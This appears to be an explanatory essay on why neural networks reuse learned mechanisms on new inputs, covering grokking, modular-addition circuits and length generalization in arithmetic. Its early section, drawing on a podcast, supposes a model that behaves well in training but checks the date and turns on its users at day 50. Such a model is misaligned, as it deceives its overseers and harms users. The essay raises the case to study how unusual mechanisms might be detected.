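# Why trained models reuse the same mechanism on new inputs, and how to tell when they do

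## The question: nearly every input is new, so why is nearly every mechanism not?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the program produces good outputs on a set of examples. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and people run the network on their own inputs, such as a question about last night's news, a sum, or a photograph of a dog. Hardly any of these inputs appeared among the training examples, but the network often handles them well. Researchers call this generalization.

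In a July 2023 interview for the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan and Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, discussed how to notice when an AI system starts to reason in a way it never did in training. Filan brought up a system that works as a journalist and meets a story unlike any before it, a coup in Russia whose leader gave up after a day. Xu thought that if the system reported this story as usual, that would need explaining. The world is "combinatorially vast", he said, so "why is not every input this crazy novel thing for your AI?" His answer, which he called handwavy, was that the system abstracts, and applies forms of reasoning that hold across many possible news stories. He gave the simpler example of a model that learns to add two numbers, then uses the same algorithm to add two numbers bigger than any it has seen.

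Xu's answer has a longer history in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that generalization arises from shared computation, meaning that many inputs pass through the same learned steps. This is still a hypothesis, and it may hold for addition but not for journalism.

### Too many inputs for a table

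There are 10¹⁰ strings of ten digits, counting those that begin with zeros, so there are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of them to add. Text has far more possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose tokenizer researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*ExpertMuon-Compass*, 2026). Rounding that to 50,000 gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts.

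DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large current model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a complete worked addition, there would still be three million pairs of ten-digit numbers for each token. For the 20-token prompts, the ratio is about 3 × 10⁸⁰ prompts per training token.

The weights also could not hold a table with one entry per input. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 1.6 trillion weights hold some 6 trillion bits. A table of all the ten-digit sums needs about 34 bits per entry, or 3.4 × 10²¹ bits in total, which is roughly 600 million times more than the weights could hold. This extrapolation is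 rough because the largest models in the study had only 1.5 billion weights, but even at 16 bits per weight, the physical limit for a half-precision number, the table would be over 100 million times too big.

Some real inputs do repeat, since they aren't random draws from these enormous sets. To measure how often, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the cutoff date of the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, and searched the Pile for every sequence in them. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were new, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences and all of the 100-token sequences. New text consists largely of old pairs in new arrangements. Text held out from the same source as the training data (in-distribution text) repeats somewhat more, but in *Bigger Model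 or Bigger Table?* (2026) only 11.0% of the 13-token sequences in such text occurred in the training portion, and 1.0% of the 50-token sequences. Numbers longer than any in training are a harder kind of new input because they come from a different source (out-of-distribution).

So a network that does well across inputs like these must treat a great many of them alike. But we can't tell from the counting alone which inputs it treats alike, or whether the rule they share is the right one. For example, a network that adds each column but forgets to carry applies one compact rule to all 10²⁰ pairs. It gets 42 + 35 right but returns 75 for 47 + 38. If its training examples contained no carries, it would make no errors in training. More generally, for any finite set of inputs, infinitely many algorithms give the same outputs. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) therefore ranks agreement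 on outputs as the weakest kind of sameness two algorithms can have.

Lack of room may not be the main reason that training finds shared rules. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division modulo a prime, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and showed each network half of the possible problems. Some of the smaller networks generalized immediately, even though they had room to memorize all the training answers. By contrast, the results of Morris and colleagues on real text seem to point to lack of room, since their models memorized particular examples until their capacity filled up and only then shifted towards general, reusable patterns.

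Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast networks learn the rule with how fast they memorize. They measured how long networks of each size took to learn the division and to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Small networks learned the division faster. Memorization sped up more steeply with size, and delayed generalization first appeared near the size at which memorization became faster than learning the division, though with a consistent offset that the theory doesn't explain. So, at least in this toy setting, training can find a shared rule even when the network has ample room to memorize the examples.

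### New inputs and new mechanisms

An input is novel if it was absent from training. A mechanism is the way a particular network's weights produce its output on an input, and it is novel if the network never used it during training. A network can process a novel input without using a novel mechanism, and all four combinations of novel and familiar are possible.

| | Mechanism already used in training | Mechanism not used in training |
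|---|---|---|
| **Input seen in training** | The model meets 47 + 38 again and adds it as before. | The model gives its old answer to an old prompt, but further training has moved the work to other parts of the network. |
| **Input not seen in training** | The model adds numbers larger than any in training, with the algorithm it learned there. | A model trained on days 1 to 40 checks the date, finds that it is day 50, and turns on its users. |

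The top right cell is possible only if the network's weights change, since a network with fixed weights and no randomness must process an identical input identically. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed such a case in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Over most of training, the model's accuracy on one task stayed between 94 and 100%, while the smallest group of internal parts they could find that carried the answer changed size twelve times, ranging from one part to five.

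The day-50 model comes from the conversation between Xu and Filan. Xu calls the mechanisms active in training the "normal reason" for a behaviour. The model's date check gives the same result throughout training, so any explanation of its good behaviour has to depend on that result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails. Filan wasn't sure that this makes the mechanism new, because on a coarse enough description the model has followed one plan since the first day.

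### Function, algorithm, mechanism

Some of that disagreement comes from confusing three levels of description, which a small sum can separate. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and for 47 and 38 the output is 85. An algorithm is a description of steps that get from the inputs to the output, and it doesn't depend on any particular network. The school method is one algorithm: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Rounding is another: 38 is nearly 40, so add 47 + 40 = 87, then subtract the extra 2. Both give 85 here and agree on every other pair, so they compute the same function.

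The mechanism is how a particular network implements the algorithm. Two networks that both follow the school method would have different mechanisms if one concentrated the carry in a few units and the other spread it over hundreds.

Cognitive scientists have long made similar distinctions. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) draws on Zenon Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only when they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture (roughly, the same built-in operations).

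How a network gets 85 matters because methods that agree on this sum can give different results on new inputs. A network that has only stored every two-digit sum also returns 85, but it has no stored answer for 4,712 + 3,865.

The answer to Xu's question, though, depends on what counts as the "same" mechanism. If the whole network counts as one mechanism, every input uses it and the question is trivial. But different inputs produce different internal numbers, so no mechanism is ever reused if those numbers have to match exactly. A useful standard has to lie somewhere between these extremes. Researchers haven't agreed where, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

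### Looking inside a network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. The heads and MLP blocks all read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it.

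Heads and blocks are convenient units because the designers put them there, but the network's computation may not divide into those units. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things.

A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections that somebody claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers test such claims by interfering with the network. In ablation, they switch a part off, or replace its output with an average or with a value from another input, and check how the behaviour changes. Activation patching is more targeted. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". If Mary is the giver instead, it should continue with "John". Researchers then repeat the first run, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the second. If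 the model switches to "John", that head carries information that decides the answer.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it. The score depends heavily on what counts as outside. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared a strict test, which keeps only the circuit's connections, with a looser and more common one, which keeps every outgoing connection from any part of the model where one of the circuit's connections starts. The looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

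### Same mechanism in one network, or in two?

Xu's puzzle is about whether a single network uses the same mechanism on two different inputs. Whether two networks use the same mechanism is a separate question. Correct answers alone are not enough to settle either question.

He and colleagues constructed two tiny networks, one with loops and one without, that have identical output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

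Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that they could patch to switch the output correctly more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m on the John-and-Mary task. The runs differed only in the random seed, and their accuracy ranged from 91 to 99%. The smallest set was one attention head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

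Two networks with different numbers of heads might still run the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes models whose algorithms do differ. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, built each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored at least 96%. This shows that models with similar scores can run different algorithms, but not how often training produces such models, since Sun and Toneva built these to differ.

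The same ambiguity arises inside a single network. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized list. In six trained models, ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts, which nobody could have known from the correct answers alone.

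It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see two mechanisms where there is one. Makou and colleagues also extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a plain copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, so a reader of the diagrams would naturally infer two mechanisms. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of token also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result from a similar check on different tasks, where circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another.

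## Modular addition: a small network replaces a memorized table with one formula

Addition modulo 113 wraps around at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Each of the two inputs can be any whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 possible pairs. That is few enough to test a network on every pair missing from its training set.

Small networks trained on this task often show an effect called grokking. They soon answer all the training pairs correctly but keep failing on nearly all the others for thousands more passes through the same data. Then they start to get the unseen pairs right as well. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network computes, and much of the later research builds on or disputes their answer.

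Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 units. It read the two numbers and an equals sign, then produced a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number entered as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 6 as the number after 5. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It had memorized the training pairs after roughly 1,400 passes, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000, then climbed to almost 100%.

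### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle. With 113 equal steps to a full turn, 100 sits at 318.6° and 30 at 95.6°. Those angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles in that form, it has to multiply, using two identities from school trigonometry:

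cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. With k = 1, the cosines for 100 and 30 are 0.750 and −0.097, and the sines are −0.662 and 0.995. The first identity gives 0.586 and the second gives 0.811, which are the cosine and sine of 54.2°.

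The last step compares this result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, including zero, and here that happens only if c is the right answer. So 17 scores 1 and every other value of c scores less.

With one frequency, though, it isn't much less. The neighbours 16 and 18 both score 0.998. Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and every k from 1 to 112 just puts the same numbers on the same 113 points in a different order. Two wrong answers always land one step from the right one. But which two depends on k. At k = 14 they are 9 and 25, while 18 is far away. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up their scores. For 100 + 30, with all five counting equally, some of the candidates score as follows:

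| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **17 (correct)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **18** | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| **25** | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| **33** | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33 (1 ties with it), so a lead of 0.002 has grown to 2.41.

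No part of this procedure is specific to one pair of numbers. The network stores one position per number, and 100 appears in nearly 70 of the training pairs, so training determines its position even if 100 never appears with 30. The same is true of 30. The weights that then multiply and compare are the same for all pairs, but a table needs a separate entry for 100 + 30. The formula doesn't extend to 113, which has no symbol or stored position, whereas ordinary addition with carries works on numbers of any length.

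### Evidence that the network uses the formula

Nanda and colleagues first tested how well the formula reproduced the network's scores for every pair of numbers and every candidate answer. They fitted only one weight per frequency, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

A formula can fit well without describing what the network does, so the researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the computation to see how the loss (the network's measure of error) changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. They then restricted the output of the MLP block to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the loss halved. When they deleted those ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.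 Four more training runs gave similar results, although each network used a different set of three or four frequencies.

These tests leave little doubt that the answers depend on a few circular patterns. They give less direct evidence of how the network combines its two inputs, and later researchers disagree about this.

To study the long plateau, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage of training and measured the damage to its results on the *training* pairs. This should do little damage if the network is using a memorized table. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the damage grew steadily, while the network's ordinary results did not change. So the formula was gradually taking over pairs that the network already answered correctly. The jump on unseen pairs came afterwards, as training removed what remained of the table.

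Nobody could have used this measure to forecast the jump, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

### Why training drops the table

The table and the formula both get every training pair right, so it isn't obvious why training replaces the table with the formula. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights.

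Once all the training answers are correct, the network can still lower its loss by raising the right answer's logit further above the rest. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If two mechanisms both give right answers, training can do better by strengthening the one that produces more logit for a given size of weights. Varma and colleagues call that mechanism more efficient, and they measure the size of the weights by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

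A memorized table has to store each new training pair, so its norm must grow to keep the same confidence. The formula already gives the right answer for the new pair and needs no change. For the same confidence, the table should need a smaller norm than the formula when there are very few examples, and a larger one when there are many. The two need the same norm at a critical training set size in between.

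To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that used only one of the two mechanisms. They made pure memorizers by training on random answers, which follow no rule. They made nearly pure formula users by training on large datasets, and checked that trigonometric patterns accounted for over 95% of the output. For the memorizers, the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training examples. It stayed flat for the formula users, though it varied a good deal between networks with different random starting weights.

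The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the formula will return to memorizing if training continues on too small a part of the old data. The formula still gets every remaining example right, but below the critical size the table can fit them with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the drop came at the same place whether weight decay was strong or weak, as they had predicted. They saw ungrokking on other tasks too.

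The researchers thought a network trained on close to the critical number of pairs might combine the memorized table with the formula. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at middling accuracy on unseen pairs, one of them at 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

I would not expect a good general rule to be permanent, then, even where every example still agrees with it.

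Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not account for the grokking other researchers have seen without weight decay, which is slower and harder to produce. They suspect that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also assume, without explaining why, that the formula is slower to learn than the table. Song and Ye's comparison of learning speeds is relevant to this assumption because it relates the delay to the size of the network. Barez and colleagues report that changing the size of the starting weights can also cause or eliminate grokking.

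### Is training a search for short programs?

Some researchers propose, based on cases like this one, that deep learning in general works by searching for short programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. The idea goes back to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal from the 1960s in which a learner considers every possible program and favours the shorter ones. No computer can carry that out, but these researchers propose that training arrives at something similar by other means.

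Besides modular addition, evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a car detector built from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Simpler detectors for edges and curves were shared among many objects. Supporters also point to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks that generalize well on real labels could also memorize random ones. So lack of room to memorize can't explain why these networks generalized, just as it can't for Song and Ye's small networks. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations, as might happen if training led them all to the same few good programs.

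Researchers can rarely read a network this completely, and the modular addition network, which had one layer and was trained with strong weight decay, may be an exception. Those who think other networks also reuse mechanisms point to a study by Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip running Atari games and could not determine how it worked, even though it was certainly running programs. A network with messy internals may likewise still reuse a mechanism, but the messiness isn't evidence that it does.

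It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain one program and not another. Programs are discrete, but weights can change by any amount, so a network can move gradually from a table to a formula. The networks that stopped at middling accuracy seem to contain some of both. Supporters still have to explain how gradient descent finds good programs in an enormous space when it only follows the local slope of the loss.

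Weight decay penalizes the norm of the weights, not the length of a program, so it doesn't necessarily favour the shortest rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes simple networks, with one hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers, that use every available frequency. For modulus 113 that would be 56 frequencies, though five are plenty. The extra frequencies widen the gap between right and wrong answers, so in this design training seems to favour a large margin over a short description. Modular addition shows that training can find a compact rule made of reusable steps, but it doesn't show that training generally finds the shortest one.

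### The clock and the pizza

Training doesn't always produce the method above, even for this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and described a second method that also starts from numbers on a circle. They call the method that adds angles the clock and the second method the pizza.

The pizza method can be shown on a clock face with 0 in place of 12. It uses the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. For 1 and 5, this point lies towards 3 o'clock. For 2 and 4, it lies in the same direction but further out, and for 7 and 11 it lies towards 9 o'clock. All three pairs sum to 6 modulo 12, and their halfway points fall on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the answer is the sum whose line is nearest the halfway point. The method is called the pizza because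 these lines cut the face into thin slices.

Finding the halfway point takes only addition. The network then has to treat opposite ends of a line as equivalent, which it can do with absolute values that are easy to build from MLP units. The clock method needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

The pizza has a weakness. The points halfway between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both the centre of the face, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the score for a candidate c is

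|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the six circles in such a network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

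The extra factor also distinguishes the two methods, because the logit for the right answer should depend on a − b in the pizza method but not in the clock method. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low score means strong dependence. A transformer with ordinary attention scored 0.85, and one whose attention they had fixed to a constant, so that it couldn't multiply, scored 0.17. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits for each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

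Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at levels between those extremes. Networks with low levels mostly learned the pizza method, and those with high levels mostly learned the clock method. The switch came at a higher level in wider networks, and some networks appeared to mix the two methods. Many fitted neither description. By their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and they did not determine how those networks compute their answers.

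### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows that a number can be recovered from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

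Because 113 is prime, it has no such divisors, but the circles can provide approximate clues. At frequency 14, the nearest numbers to 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. A unit tuned to 17 at that frequency responds to all five numbers, most strongly to 17. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different group, and the right answer is the only number that ranks at the top in all of them.

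This account explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for modulus n, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough at modulus 113, and 12 at modulus one million, to give the correct answer a 50% chance of leading by a tenth of the top score (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1). In trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks also tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders, as the theorem would suggest.

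However, the unifying description is very permissive. By the paper's proof, any unit whose response follows a wave around the circle counts as responding to an approximate coset. If a network's units all respond this way, it is hard to see how a difference between clock and pizza could count against the claim. Much of the disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is over what "algorithm" should mean. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues include the choice between multiplying and taking absolute values.

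Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also dispute the facts. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), they argue that networks with ordinary attention don't really implement the clock in their first hidden layer. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the units in groups that shared a frequency. A clock should place the pairs on a circle at this stage, according to their sum. But in networks with either ordinary or constant attention, the pairs mostly filled a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, so both designs looked like pizzas. The same disc appeared in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A design that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two positions separate.

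The match between the two attention designs is close but incomplete. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found small, statistically significant differences in how the units were tuned, and some units in the ordinary-attention networks responded to products of the inputs, as a clock requires. They also recalculated the measures that Zhong and colleagues had used, and values of the measure based on a − b overlapped heavily between the designs. Another measure, which compares the output's sensitivity to each input, still separated the designs strongly on average, though not in every case. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the designs are very close under all metrics.

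Whether the two designs work the same way therefore depends on the level of description. They compute the same function, and they share a strategy if combining clues from several circles counts as a strategy. Their first hidden layers have nearly the same shape, but they differ in how much they multiply. Even two training runs of the same design differ in their individual weights and frequencies.

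The choice of level also matters within a single network. Suppose that, on one circle in a pizza network, one pair of numbers lies close together and another pair lies almost opposite each other. The same weights process both pairs, and one formula describes both results. But that circle contributes strongly to the first answer and almost nothing to the second, which has to come from the other circles. If each circle counts as a separate mechanism, the two pairs rely on different mechanisms, even if both were in the training set.

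## Adding numbers longer than any seen in training

In the modular addition networks, training had to find a position for every number, so the method stopped at 112. Ordinary addition has no such limit, because people write all numbers with the same ten digits and add them one column at a time. For 4,712 + 3,865, the columns from right to left give:

- 2 + 5 = 7, write 7
- 1 + 6 = 7, write 7
- 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1
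- 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8

Adding two numbers by hand takes one rule, applied to every column from right to left: add the two digits and any incoming carry, write the last digit of the result, and carry 1 if the result is 10 or more. The incoming carry is always 0 or 1, so the rule has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A few thousand random three-digit sums will almost certainly contain all of them, and a 100-digit sum contains no others. A network that learned this rule from short sums could therefore add numbers of any length, provided it could keep repeating the rule. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on inputs longer than any seen in training.

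Only the carry connects one column to the next, but a single carry can pass through many columns. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,445, the ones column produces a carry, and each of the remaining columns adds up to 9 and passes the carry on, so the answer is 1,000,000,000. If the second number ended in 4, the answer would be 999,999,999. A model that writes its answer in the usual order has to work out these carries before it writes the first digit.

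Many experiments make the task easier by writing numbers backwards, with the ones digit first. A language model produces its answer one token at a time and can read what it has already written, so it can handle one column per step. It can recompute the carry from the previous column, because that column produced a carry exactly when the digit written for it is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. The model still has to find the right digits and carry for each column, including at positions it never reached in training.

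### Shared weights and new positions

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which seems to be what a repeated rule requires. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that, position information aside, one fixed set of weights defines an output for inputs of any length. But a model needs position information to tell the tens digit of a number from its hundreds digit, so designers supply position encodings, which are numbers that mark where each token stands.

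In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied the effect of these encodings on a task without arithmetic. A model with a single attention head had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. One version used learned absolute encodings, which give each position its own list of numbers. The other used rotary encodings, which rotate each vector by an angle proportional to its position before the head compares the vectors.

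When the model had to copy the token one place back, the rotary version was 100% accurate at 12 tokens and 83% accurate at 48. The absolute version also scored 100% at trained lengths, but only about 7% at longer ones, where guessing would give 5%.

The absolute version fails because positions 17 and later never occur in training, so no example adjusts their encodings. These encodings keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero under weight decay. The weights applied to them are unchanged, but the input is meaningless, and the head still favours a fixed position inside the old range.

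With rotary encodings, the comparison depends only on the difference between two angles, and so only on the distance between the two tokens. The calculation resembles the modular addition clock. In a simplified description of the trained head, a token that lies s places from the target gets an average score proportional to

g(s) = p₁ cos(sθ₁) + p₂ cos(sθ₂) + …

Here θ₁, θ₂, … are the angles of rotation per position, and p₁, p₂, … are weightings that add up to 1. The score is highest at s = 0, wherever the target is in the text. The trained head's attention did peak at the right distance in every training run and at every length tested.

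Its accuracy still fell because attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens. Each wrong token gets a small share, and longer sequences have more wrong tokens. If a wrong token gets r times the target's weight on average, the target's own weight at length L is 1/(1 + (L − 1)r). Singh and colleagues fitted a similar curve to their results, which falls from about 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.54 at 48. So a network can apply the same learned rule to a longer input and still make more mistakes.

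The distance back to the digits a model needs depends on the length of the numbers it is adding. When it adds two four-digit numbers and writes the answer backwards, the two digits it needs are always 4 and 9 places back. With 20-digit numbers, they are 20 and 41 places back. A head that has learned only the shorter distances will read the wrong digits in a longer sum, even if it applies its rule perfectly.

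### Numbering the columns

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that lining up digits is harder for transformers than adding them. They designed Abacus embeddings, position encodings that restart the count at each number. The numbers are written backwards, so the ones digits of both inputs and the answer get the same encoding, the tens digits get the next one, and so on. The model can then find the digits of a column by their shared encoding, however long the numbers are.

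The codes are learned and absolute, so any code left untrained would be useless here too. The researchers therefore started the count at a random value between 1 and 100 during training. A 20-digit number might use codes 1 to 20 in one batch and 81 to 100 in another, so all the codes up to about 120 got some training.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) trained small models from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. On longer numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. A version that also ran some of its layers more than once, and fed the input back in at each layer, reached 99.1%. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the number of passes grow with the length of the problem, as the number of columns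 in a sum does.

Abacus embeddings mark which digits belong together. The model still has to learn the 200 cases and work out the carries, so the large improvement suggests that lining up the digits was the harder part. The embeddings help less with other tasks. Models trained to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits got fewer than 5% of lists right when both limits rose to 30.

Random positions also help with copying, according to *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026). An older way to help models add longer numbers is to write a letter beside each digit to mark its column. McLeish and colleagues report that this was unreliable. Among models that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. All the runs trained on the same sums, but only some learned a method that works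 on longer numbers.

### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs?

Zhou and colleagues tried to predict this from the task itself. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They defined a more restricted version called RASP-L and conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

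- One transformer can perform the task correctly at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

For addition, a training set without any carries would violate the last condition.

The conjecture is a version of the short-program idea from modular addition, but it measures length in operations suited to a transformer. In one experiment, a model was given two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. Models trained on sequences of 60 or more counted almost perfectly up to 150. These models used learned absolute position encodings, but the researchers packed many sequences into each training text, so later positions were trained too.

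Nobody knew of a RASP-L program for addition in its usual format, and models trained on that format failed at new lengths. When Zhou and colleagues changed the format to allow a simple program, the models generalized strongly. The researchers didn't claim that the trained weights resemble the program. Their conjecture predicts which tasks models will generalize to new lengths, but it doesn't identify the mechanism the network uses.

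RASP-L also lacks a full formal definition, so later theorists have mostly worked with C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check that brackets match by confirming that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point in the string. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that C-RASP programs recognize the same sets of strings as transformers that have no position encodings and round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. A program that nests its counts three deep corresponds to a transformer with three layers. The theory implies that recognizing strings of five alternating blocks of a's and b's requires three layers, and trained models with one, two and three layers scored 11%, 51% and 100% respectively.

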